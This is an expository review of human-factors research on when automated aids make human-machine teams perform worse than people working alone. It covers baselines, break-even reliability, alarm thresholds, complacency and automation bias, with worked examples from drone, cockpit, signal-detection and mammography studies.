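# When automated help makes human-machine teams perform worse

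## What it means for help to make a team worse

A human-machine team is a person and a machine that work on the same task. The machine may be an alarm, a program that marks objects in a picture, an autopilot or an AI system that drafts text. People use such machines expecting to do better, and on average they do, as Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found in *AutoAnalysis* by pooling several hundred papers on generative AI. But sometimes the person would have done better alone. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have described such cases since at least 1980.

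*Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in which 18 people searched simulated video from small drones for certain vehicles. Each five-minute video passed over 250 parked vehicles, including ten targets, which were sport-utility vehicles with the tailgate open. Participants watched one, two or four videos at once and clicked on every target they saw. Six people worked without help. Another six had a detector that put magenta corners around nine of the ten targets in each video and, wrongly, around two of the 240 other vehicles. The last six had a poorer detector, which marked six targets and five wrong vehicles.

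The people without help found 95.2% of the targets, compared with 94.4% for those with the good detector and 94.6% for those with the poor one. With six people in a group, differences this small are not evidence of harm, and the statistical tests showed no effect of the detector. The researchers had expected an improvement and planned their tests to look for one. Still, a detector that caught nine targets in ten brought no measurable gain. Carretta and colleagues suggest this was because unaided people were already close to a perfect score, and because the corners were visual, so the operator still had to scan every screen to see them.

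The person at the screen is the operator, who does the task with the machine and is responsible for the result. The detector is an aid, meaning that it gives information, alarms or advice but does not act. A machine that steered the drones or clicked on the vehicles itself would be an agent, because it would carry out part of the task. The degree of automation is how much of the task the machine takes over, from gathering information to carrying out the action.

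The unaided baseline is how well people do a task without the machine. If the same people do worse on the same task with the machine, the difference is a loss from assistance. The 95.2% only approximates this baseline, because Carretta and colleagues put different people in each group. A chance difference between the groups in eyesight or patience could produce a gap of less than one point, or hide a larger one.

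Reliability is the share of cases in which the machine's output is correct, so it depends heavily on which cases are counted. The good detector was right about 247 of all 250 vehicles (98.8%), and the poor one about 241 (96.4%). Their reliability falls to 90% and 60% if only targets are counted. The crossover point is the reliability below which a team does worse than its unaided baseline. A common estimate puts it near 70%, but that figure is of little use without knowing which cases were counted.

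An operator who acts on the machine's output depends on it. Over-dependence is following the output when it is wrong, and under-dependence is rejecting it when it is right. The magenta corners work like an alarm, and people can depend on an alarm in two ways. Compliance is responding when it sounds, and reliance is assuming that all is well when it is silent. Someone who clicks on a wrongly marked hatchback has complied with a false alarm, while someone who skips a target because no corners surround it has relied on the absence of an alarm.

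### Three baselines

Carretta and colleagues compared the team with the person alone. Researchers can also compare the team with the machine alone, or with whichever of the two does better alone, and these comparisons can give different results. In the drone task, the team with the good detector found more targets than the detector marked (94.4% against 90%) but slightly fewer than people found unaided.

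The opposite pattern is just as possible. Suppose an operator and a machine each judge the same 100 cases, and the operator then judges them again, this time seeing the machine's answers.

| Correct judgements | Cases the machine gets right (80) | Cases the machine gets wrong (20) | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Machine alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Team | 72 | 4 | 76 |

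The team beats the operator alone by six cases and loses to the machine alone by four. It is correct to say both that the machine made the operator better and that the operator made the machine worse, so "worse" has no meaning here unless the speaker names the baseline.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. With the same design applied to pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. The bird result shows complementarity, meaning that the team did better than either the person or the machine alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this synergy. They use "human augmentation" for the weaker result in which the team beats only the person, as with the hotel reviews.

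The right comparison depends on the decision being made. When law or safety rules out letting the machine work alone, it is natural to compare the team with a person working without it, because the choice is whether to give that person the machine. If an employer can hand the whole task to the machine, a team that scores 76 is a poor choice when the machine alone scores 80.

Some experiments use another baseline, a team made up entirely of people. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task Affects Team* (2025) found that human-only teams outperformed teams with a supposed AI member, which a human expert actually controlled, and that the gap grew as the task became harder. This comparison measures the effect of replacing a human teammate. It doesn't show whether the remaining people would have done better without a replacement, which would have to be true for the assistance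 to have made the team worse.

### What a single score leaves out

Even with the baseline fixed, a team can gain on one measure and lose on another. An operator who clicks on every marked vehicle without checking it will work faster but make more mistakes. One who checks every mark may make fewer mistakes but miss a radio call. If the rare mistake is an attack on the wrong vehicle, good average speed and accuracy are weak evidence that the team is safe.

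Carretta and colleagues saw a version of this in an earlier experiment that used real video and no detector. As participants went from one video to four, they still found about 75% of the targets, but their average number of false alarms rose from 1.37 to 4.83. Anyone who counted only the targets found would have concluded that the three extra videos did not hurt performance.

The mistakes that matter also differ between tasks. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) examined the blurring of faces in video to protect privacy, where a missed face exposes somebody and a needless box takes a moment of the annotator's time. The study built two aids from one face detector, a "zealous" one designed to miss few faces and a "restrained" one designed to produce few false boxes. The two could score the same on a single measure of accuracy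 but leave the annotator with quite different work.

Performance measures also do not capture everything that help demands of the operator. Help can add to workload, which is the demand that all current tasks together place on the operator's attention. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) tested a program that advised an operator in charge of several drones on what to do next. Operators found 20% more targets with it, but the advice also gave them more to attend to on top of the drones' requests, so the researchers assessed cognitive load separately. Pooling many studies does not remove the difficulty, because putting speed, accuracy and creative quality on one statistical scale does not make them equal in practice, as Vaccaro and colleagues caution in their 2026 analysis.

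A team can also do better on average while doing worse on some kinds of case. In the invented example, the team gets six more cases right than the operator alone. With help, the operator gets 10 fewer right on the 20 cases where the machine fails (4 instead of 14), but 16 more right on the rest. The help therefore does net harm if an error on the cases where the machine fails is more than 1.6 times as harmful as an error on the others (16 divided by 10). That ratio is plausible because machines often fail on unusual cases, and in some jobs those cases are the reason for employing an operator.

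### The argument that optional help cannot hurt

Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, identify an assumption behind the supply of automated aids to soldiers, that person and computer together will achieve more than either would alone. That is a bold claim, and the bird and hotel scores show that it sometimes fails. A more modest claim looks much safer. If the operator is free to disregard the help, then surely the help can do no damage. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

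1. The help contains something useful.
2. Receiving and checking it costs nothing.
3. The operator can weigh it correctly, or ignore it.
4. The operator stays as able as before.

Therefore the assisted team does at least as well as the operator alone.

Let A be the set of ways the operator could do the task alone, and B the set of ways available with the machine. If the help takes no time or effort to use and leaves the operator unchanged, B includes everything in A, because the operator can always ignore the machine and carry on as before. The best result in B is therefore at least as good as the best in A, or max(B) ≥ max(A), so an operator who chooses well within B cannot do worse than the unaided baseline.

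The conclusion does not need the first premise. An operator who received pure noise, knew to ignore it, and could do so without any time or effort would still match the unaided baseline. Useful help would raise the team above that baseline. A bad machine therefore causes a loss only if the operator spends time or effort on its output, believes it, or changes because of it. Low reliability still matters because it removes the gain that might have offset those effects. Accurate but redundant help also lacks that gain, and the corners round vehicles that people would have spotted anyway may be an example.

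In most real work, automated help seems to take time to use, because operators must read advice, check it against what they can see, and repair anything the machine has done badly. How much losing that time matters depends on mission complexity, meaning how many things the operator must handle, how fast they change, how uncertain they are and how much they depend on one another. In the Air Force experiment, going from one video to four raised participants' own ratings of their workload from 10.8 to 56.3. Attention spent on a false mark does more harm on a crowded screen than on a quiet one. Help can also make work for colleagues, who must ask or guess what the machine has changed if they don't know.

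Over-dependence breaks the third premise. "You can always ignore it" is true of advice as a whole, but to ignore only the bad advice, an operator has to recognise it, and that may take the same knowledge as doing the task unaided. In the invented example, an operator who followed the machine exactly when it was right, and otherwise kept to their own judgement, would get 80 + 14 = 94 cases right, whereas the team got 76. Under-dependence is a milder fault here because rejecting good advice, by itself, only returns the operator to the unaided baseline. The team does worse than that baseline only if there is some further harm, such as time lost reading the rejected advice.

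Whether an operator can recognise and ignore bad advice depends partly on two features of the machine. The first is transparency, which is how far the machine shows what it is doing, why, what it expects and how sure it is. Good explanations should make bad advice easier to recognise, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer should make it harder. The second is the degree of automation. If the machine has already acted, the operator can no longer ignore a bad decision and can only try to undo it.

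The premise that the operator stays as able as before can fail over time. Skills fade without practice, and a person who has stopped following a task cannot pick it up at a moment's notice. That operator can no longer work in B in all the ways that were possible in A, so ignoring the machine does not restore the old score.

### From Bainbridge to Parasuraman and Riley

Most of these objections were in print by 1983. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants and flight decks, where designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to people. Operators had to watch the automatic system and take over if it failed, and Bainbridge thought both tasks were close to impossible. Even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Taking over requires manual skills, which deteriorate without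 use, and a sense of what the plant is doing, which takes time to build up. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire that sense. Operators of automated systems usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than average even though they have had less practice.

Bainbridge also cites a study, presented by A. R. Ephrath in 1980, in which a system performed worse with computer aiding than without it, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. But she also cites evidence that help can improve performance. In another study, by Ephrath and L. R. Young, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but control in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. In *The ironies of automation... still going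 strong at 30?* (2012), Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues used case studies from three domains to find out where Bainbridge's ironies persist.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined three terms that much later work adopted. *Use* is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions, and *disuse* is neglecting it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and so gave up much of the benefit. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the night-shift operators would switch the process to manual unless managers were present.

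Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, which they trace to designers who forget how rare the dangerous condition is. When a video contains ten targets, the good drone detector makes nine correct marks and two false ones, so 82% of its marks are right. If the video contains only one target, the same detector makes on average 0.9 correct marks and still about two false ones, so only 31% of its marks are right. An operator then has a reason to learn to disregard the detector, but will sometimes do so when it has found the target.

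Parasuraman and Riley's fourth term, *abuse*, describes designers and managers automating functions without giving enough thought to how this affects human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the machine. They add that abuse can promote misuse and disuse.

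## How accurate an aid must be before it helps

An aid helps if it corrects more of an operator's mistakes than it causes. This is easy to work out for a task with yes-or-no answers.

### The break-even condition

Suppose an operator must say whether each of many pictures contains a target. Working alone, the operator is right in a share h of cases. The aid gives its own answer for every picture and is right in a share m. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that the operator is no more likely to fail on the pictures the aid gets wrong than on any others. When the two agree, the operator has no reason to change anything. They can disagree in two ways:

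- The aid is right and the operator wrong in m(1 − h) of all cases. Let a be the share of these in which the operator accepts the advice. Each acceptance turns a mistake into a correct answer.
- The aid is wrong and the operator right in h(1 − m) of all cases. Let b be the share of these in which the operator accepts the advice. Each acceptance turns a correct answer into a mistake.

The aid therefore changes the operator's accuracy by

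m(1 − h)a − h(1 − m)b

If an operator is right 80% of the time and an aid is right 65% of the time, the aid could correct the operator in 13% of cases (0.65 × 0.20) and mislead the operator in 28% (0.80 × 0.35). An operator who settles every disagreement by tossing a coin accepts half of the good corrections and half of the bad ones. This operator gains 6.5 points, loses 14, and ends up at 72.5%, which is worse than working alone. An operator who accepts 80% of the good corrections and only 20% of the bad ones gains 10.4 points, loses 5.6, and ends up at 84.8%, which is better than working alone.

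Rearranging the formula shows that there is a loss whenever

b/a > [m/(1 − m)] ÷ [h/(1 − h)]

The right-hand side is the odds that the aid is correct divided by the odds that the operator is correct. Here that is 1.86 divided by 4, or 0.46, so the operator gains only if they accept bad advice less than about half as readily as good advice.

The ratio b/a measures how well the operator tells bad advice from good. If it is 1, the operator cannot tell them apart, and the aid has to be at least as accurate as the operator to avoid doing harm. The table gives the crossover point for some other values.

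| Operator's accuracy alone | Crossover if b/a = 1 | Crossover if b/a = 0.5 | Crossover if b/a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 69% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 83% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% |

A crossover near 70% is therefore right for some operators and badly wrong for others. An aid that helps a novice can harm the performance of an expert who treats its advice the same way. Experts may also be better at spotting bad advice, which would lower b, and the formula doesn't determine which effect is larger.

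An aid that is less accurate than its operator can still help, as the study with pictures of birds showed. People alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%. If their errors were independent, accepting every good correction would have added about 14 points. People gained 9 points with the AI, so under the same assumption they must have rejected more than three quarters of the advice that would have changed a right answer to a wrong one.

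Independence is a strong assumption, because people and machines often make errors on the same cases. In the example of the 80% operator and the 65% aid, both would be wrong in 7% of cases if their errors were independent. If both are wrong in 14%, the aid can correct the operator in only 6% of cases and mislead the operator in 21%, so the break-even value of b/a falls from 0.46 to 0.29. Shared errors make it harder for the team to gain when the aid is less accurate than the operator.

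The formula also leaves out the time advice takes, and it assumes that operators look at each case as carefully as they would alone. That assumption is false in some of the experiments below.

### Where the figure of 70% comes from

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, pooled experiments that compared people using an imperfect aid with people using none, and count 20 studies and 35 comparisons. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, reworked the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration and count 16 studies. Operators in these studies could see all the raw information the aid used and knew from training or instructions that it made mistakes.

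Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons from studies that tested several levels of reliability scored +2 or −2. The straight line they fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%). Reliability had a larger effect when workload was high.

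Scores of this kind depend on the size of the study, since a small experiment can miss a large effect. Rein and colleagues therefore used effect size, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation (Cohen's d, for which 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 large). They dropped several studies that had no proper baseline and added three, which left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line crosses zero benefit at 65% reliability, close to the earlier figure, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much aids helped.

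A more serious problem is that every negative effect in the reworked data came from two studies by one research group, using similar tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that without those two studies, the data contain no crossover. Some quite weak aids also helped a great deal. In an artificial search task, an aid that was right 67% of the time produced effects of around 3, which is very large.

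The studies also measure reliability differently. One detection aid in Rein and colleagues' data helped even though it caught only 40% of the events and only 40% of its alarms were true. Its reliability score is 95% because the score also counts every quiet moment in which the aid correctly stayed silent. Drone studies often had no defined quiet events to count, so their scores leave out correct silences. Plotting both kinds of score on one axis makes the position of the crossover hard to interpret.

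The Federal Aviation Administration wanted to know whether Conflict Probe, a program that warns up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft may come too close, was accurate enough to give to more controllers. Rein and colleagues found that the program's reliability was above their confidence interval when they counted all the pairs of aircraft it had correctly given no warning about, and below the interval when they counted none of them. They concluded that controllers would have to help decide which pairs to count.

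### The experiments that found a loss

The two studies with negative effects come from the University of Illinois. The first, Dixon and Wickens's *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006), reports two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. They flew a simulated drone through a series of legs, searched for targets on the way, and watched four gauges for system failures. An aid sounded an alert when it detected a failure. The gauges had green and red zones, so anyone who checked them could see at once whether the alert was true.

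The weaker aids were nominally 67% reliable, though Rein and colleagues put their reliability at 64%. One version caught 94% of failures, but a third of its alerts were false. The other caught only 67% of failures but gave few false alerts. False alarms were associated with worse performance on the gauges, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks. All four effects that Rein and colleagues calculated for these aids are negative, from −0.42 to −0.78, though only two are statistically significant. An aid with 80% reliability did not help either, with effects of −0.33 and −0.02.

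That 80% aid is well above the supposed crossover, yet it brought no measurable gain. This may be because people who can read a gauge at a glance make few mistakes, so h is close to 1 and, by the formula, an aid must be very accurate to add anything.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) used a similar task in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, with 39 student pilots and aids that were 60% reliable. Some failures happened while the pilot was just flying (low workload), and others while the pilot was inspecting a target through the drone's camera (high workload).

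| Result on the gauges | No aid | Perfect aid | 60% aid, mostly false alarms | 60% aid, mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

When pilots had little else to do, the 60% aids more than halved their response time without reducing their accuracy. When they were busy, their accuracy with the same aids was far below the unaided baseline. Each pilot saw only ten failures, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between the two levels of workload was statistically significant.

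Bad advice alone cannot explain a fall from 92% to 42%. The aid that gave mostly false alarms missed just one failure in ten. If pilots had watched the gauges as well as before but acted only when the aid had also sounded, they would still have caught about 83% of failures (0.92 × 0.90), assuming the errors were independent. The real pilots must have been looking at the gauges less, or later. Eye tracking supports this. They took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with a perfect aid, and a failure lasted only 30 seconds. They had learned that many alerts were false, so they first finished what they were doing. Pilots whose aid missed failures watched the gauges more in quiet periods (18.6% of their viewing time, compared with 13% for pilots with no aid), but still caught fewer failures when they were busy.

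The second study behind the crossover used an abstract laboratory task. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked 32 students to keep a drifting ball centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Half of the 80 trials contained a failure. One aid that was 60% accurate detected all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials. Another, also 60% accurate, never gave a false alarm but detected only 8 failures. The experimenters told the students which kind of mistake to expect.

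Students with the first aid agreed with 35% of its false alarms. When the aid was right, they were correct no more than about 93% of the time, which is roughly what unaided students achieved on all trials, if they leaned towards neither answer. The aid therefore harmed these students without helping them, and their overall accuracy works out at about 82%. With h at 93% and m at 60%, the break-even value of b/a is only 0.11, so to break even they would have had to be nine times as ready to accept good advice as bad. They also took 1.91 seconds to respond to a failure, compared with 0.82 seconds without an aid.

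Students with the second aid caught 95% of the failures it missed. But they reported a failure on 18% of the normal trials on which it was correctly silent, perhaps because they were searching so hard for failures it had missed. Their overall accuracy works out at about 89%, and Dixon and colleagues found no significant difference between them and the unaided group on the gauge. The two groups with imperfect aids, taken together, kept the ball centred less well than students with no aid. Each group had only about eight students, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

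### A test with three levels of reliability

Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people a yes-or-no task with no aid or with one that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The two better aids improved performance and the 60% aid did not. These results fit a crossover at 70%, but they fit one at 62% or 80% equally well. They are also weaker evidence than the Illinois results, because they don't show that the 60% aid made performance worse.

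Bartlett and McCarley also compared their participants with an ideal decision maker who gives each source of information the weight it deserves. People came close to the ideal with the worst aid and fell furthest short with the best. They gave all the aids too little weight, but this mattered less with a 60% aid because it deserves little weight anyway. In the formula, someone who mostly ignores an aid has a small a and a small b, so the change is close to zero however reliable the aid is.

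Earlier experiments show how much of an aid's benefit people can lose. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), participants judged whether images of random dots were mainly blue or mainly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. The researchers compared the results with seven possible strategies. Under "best decides", operators know whether they or the aid are more accurate and always follow the better one. Under "coin flip", they settle disagreements at random, which is the case a = b = 0.5, so the team's accuracy is the average of h and m. Participants came closest to the two least efficient of the seven strategies.

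If people choose at random between their own answer and a weak aid's, they lose accuracy whenever the aid is worse than they are, so an aid must be much more than 70% accurate to help anyone who is good at the task. The 2021 results suggest that people do adjust somewhat when nothing else needs their attention. The drone pilots had other tasks, and even an alert they distrusted took them time to deal with.

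### Where to set the threshold

Two aids with the same reliability can make quite different mistakes. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates the two things that produce those mistakes. An alarm measures some evidence of danger and sounds when the evidence passes a threshold. Its sensitivity is how well the evidence separates dangerous cases from normal ones. Lowering the threshold catches more dangers and causes more false alarms, but leaves sensitivity unchanged. The usual measure of sensitivity is

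d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the share of real events that set off the alarm, the false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that do, and z converts a share into a distance along a bell curve. A d′ of 0 is guesswork, and a d′ of 5 is almost perfect.

As with the drone detector, a larger share of alarms are false when events are rarer. An alarm that catches 95% of events and sounds in only 5% of normal cases has a d′ of about 3.3. If events occur in 1% of cases, out of 10,000 cases it catches 95 of the 100 events but also sounds in 495 of the 9,900 normal ones, so 84% of its alarms are false. The alarm is right in 95% of all cases, but one that never sounded would be right in 99%, so reliability alone is a poor measure of an aid for rare events.

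The alarm still provides useful information. The odds against an event are 99 to 1 before the alarm sounds and about 5 to 1 afterwards. An operator who considers misses and false alarms equally bad should therefore act on much weaker evidence of their own after an alarm. Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 paper reviews experiments in which people required less evidence after an alarm and more after silence, but adjusted by less than they should have.

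Designers usually set a low threshold for alarms because a miss seems worse than a false alarm. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated the alarm and the operator as two detectors working in sequence, and found that the best threshold for the alarm alone is not the best for the team. The operator has to check each alarm, usually while doing something else, and can't give each one enough attention when there are too many.

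If the designer raises the threshold of the same alarm, it might catch 80 of the 100 events, 15 fewer than before. Because its sensitivity is fixed, false alarms would fall from 495 to about 71. More than half of the alarms would then be true, and operators might respond properly to 95% of the true ones, up from 75% when most alarms were false. Assuming operators notice nothing without an alarm, the team would catch 76 events instead of 71. The team catches more events at the higher threshold if the rate of proper responses to true alarms rises by a factor of more than 95/80, or about 1.19.

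Not all experiments support a high threshold. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe tested student pilots who had to keep a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for aircraft on course to come within three miles. They had an alert that was right about 75% of the time. For one group of 12 pilots it made equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and for another 12 it made four false alarms for every miss. The second group distinguished conflicts from safe traffic far better (a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89) and kept the cursor closer to its target.

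Dixon and colleagues found the reverse. False alarms hurt performance on the gauge more than misses did. One difference is that about 70% of alerts in the cockpit experiment were true even at the low threshold, compared with 56% for the aid that sounded on 32 normal trials. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to alarms for very rare events, where well under half of alerts may be true. They also admit that they cannot fully explain why the improvement was so large. Both experiments show that an aid's reliability alone does not predict its effect, but neither settles where the threshold should be.

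### Alarms that show how sure they are

A designer can use several thresholds instead of one. A likelihood alarm, for example, might show amber for a possible danger and red for a probable one. In principle this could help even an operator who can't recognise any of the aid's wrong answers. Suppose the 65% aid from the start is confident in a third of cases and right in 95% of those, but right in only half of the rest. An operator who is right 80% of the time could follow the aid when it is confident and ignore it otherwise. The team would then be right 85% of the time, compared with 72.5% if the operator tossed a coin over every disagreement.

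In an early study, *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had people do a tracking task while monitoring four numbers for a signal, with an alarm that indicated how likely a signal was. The alarm improved monitoring when tracking was difficult and did not affect tracking itself. They concluded that such alarms can help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to the demands on it.

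Wickens and Colcombe expected their three-level alert to help in the same way, since pilots could stay with the tracking task unless the warning was serious. They found no general benefit over an ordinary alert. In their first experiment, pilots responded faster with the three levels when tracking was easy but slower when it was hard, and their tracking was slightly worse overall. In the second, pilots spotted conflicts less accurately with the three-level alert when tracking was hard. The middle level covered the aircraft that were hardest to judge, so busy pilots may have learned from it only that they needed to look for themselves. In Colcombe's dissertation on cockpit alerts, the extra level similarly did not make up for the harm done by a lower threshold.

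In their 2017 paper, Bartlett and McCarley list six studies in which people did better with graded signals than with yes-or-no ones, and two that found no such benefit. Their own experiments also found no benefit, as performance with the 93% aid was similar whether it gave only an answer or added an estimate of its strength. Most of the published evidence therefore favours graded signals, but they help only if operators use the grades, and these participants made poor use of the aid in either form.

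Another approach is to tell operators in advance how often the alarm is right. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, did this in experiments that combined threat detection with a tracking task. Participants with this information adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than those who had to learn from experience. But everyone found out after each trial whether the alarm had been right, which may have made the information nearly redundant. Operators who seldom get such feedback might benefit more from being told.

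## Why operators follow bad advice and reject good advice

To recognise bad advice, an operator usually has to look at the pictures, gauges or documents the machine used. Some operators don't look, and others look but give the machine's answer too much or too little weight. In both cases, the assumption that people can weigh help correctly or ignore it is false.

### Complacency and automation bias

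Complacency is checking an automated system too little and therefore missing its failures, as when a drone pilot stops glancing at the gauges because the alarm has been quiet. Automation bias is letting a machine's advice replace one's own search for evidence, as when a pilot hears the alarm and shuts down an engine without looking at its gauge. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where the operator does nothing because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, where the operator follows wrong advice.

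*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains both complacency and bias by how people divide their attention. Complacency appears mainly when operators have several tasks at once. People who only have to watch the automation usually notice when it fails, but people who also have to steer or track something shift their attention to those tasks. The student drone pilots in Illinois fit this explanation because they missed failures only when they were also inspecting a target.

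Parasuraman and Manzey discuss experiments in which some people followed a wrong diagnosis even after opening the displays that contradicted it. They may have looked at the displays without taking the information in, or noticed the conflict and trusted the machine anyway.

Missing an automation failure does not by itself prove that an operator was complacent. If an aid is wrong once in 100 outputs and each check takes ten seconds, an operator who checks everything spends almost 17 minutes for every error found. A busy operator may have better uses for that time. Judging complacency requires a standard for how much checking the task deserved, and experiments often lack one.

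### How misses and false alarms change behaviour

When an aid misses events, operators learn that its silence does not mean all is well. They rely on it less and watch the raw data themselves, which protects the task the aid covers but takes attention from their other tasks. When an aid gives false alarms, operators comply less with its alerts. They respond late or not at all, which harms the task the aid covers. Dixon and Wickens found this pattern in their drone experiments.

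False alarms can do both kinds of harm, because an operator who doubts an alarm may still have to leave other work to check it. They can also make people distrust the aid when it is silent. Schuler notes that in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the aid that missed failures affected only reliance, while the one that gave false alarms affected both compliance and reliance.

Schuler also pooled earlier experiments to see how often people acted on an aid without checking it. People complied with alarms more readily when a larger share of the alarms were true, and relied on silence more readily when it was more often correct. Checking seemed to depend more on how often silence was correct than on how often alarms were true, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

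Ignoring alarms after many false ones is known as the cry-wolf effect. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), in which people ran a simulated chemical plant while doing a second task. Depending on the condition, between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. When few alarms were true and participants could not check them, they ignored a great many. They ignored far fewer when they could check, even if checking took more effort. But when the second task became harder, they went back to ignoring alarms.

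Some of this under-dependence may be sensible. If one alarm in ten is true and nobody can check which, an operator who responds to all of them responds needlessly nine times for each useful response. Ignoring them all is better unless a missed event does more harm than nine needless responses. Operators who have the time and means to check alarms don't have to choose between responding to all of them and ignoring them all.

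### The first failure after a long correct run

A long run of correct outputs is a reason to check less, but it is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. An aid that is wrong 5% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of giving 30 correct outputs in a row. An operator who has seen only that run may think the aid is nearly perfect. When the first failure comes, the operator is checking very little and doesn't know what a failure looks like. Operators therefore tend to handle a first failure worse than later ones, which researchers call the first-failure effect.

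People may quickly lose trust in a machine after it fails. Schuler cites a 2012 study by Manzey and colleagues in which errors affected people's behaviour more strongly than correct outputs did. Schuler's review also includes a 2022 study by Hutchinson and colleagues, in which participants classified ships with an aid whose reliability changed between 55% and 95%. Participants slowly increased their use of the aid when it improved, and reduced their use by a larger amount when it got worse. The same operator can therefore rely too much on an aid before its first failure and too little afterwards.

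A gradual decline is harder to notice than a sudden breakdown. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. The aid was 75% or 90% reliable during a training phase of at least 60 trials. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points, and any drop was unannounced. Participants checked the aid's outputs and pressed a button if they decided it had become worse.

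The model that Tan and colleagues fitted to the data gives these chances that a typical participant had reported a decline by the end of the 100 trials:

| Actual drop in reliability | Aid that began at 75% | Aid that began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

Tan and colleagues define a threshold as the drop in an aid's accuracy that half of participants would report. After 40 trials, the threshold was about 10 points for both the 75% aid and the 90% aid, so about half of participants would have missed even a drop that large. After 100 trials, it was 2.5 points for the 75% aid and 4.6 points for the 90% aid. Tan and colleagues suggest that people who start with a better aid are more inclined to dismiss early errors as chance.

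Participants with the 90% aid had a higher threshold for reporting a decline, but they were more often right when they reported one. They were better at telling a real drop from none, while those with the 75% aid were much more likely to report a decline that had not happened. This is what one would expect from the statistics, because a rise from 10 errors in 100 to 15 stands out more than a rise from 25 to 30.

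These conditions also made a decline easier to notice, because participants knew the aid might get worse and were checking its outputs. An operator who checks one output in five needs about five times as many outputs to see the same number of errors.

### Wrong advice in mammography

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested whether experience protects people from wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

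| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The most experienced group had only five radiologists, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

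Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own. The falls in the table therefore don't measure a loss caused by assistance.

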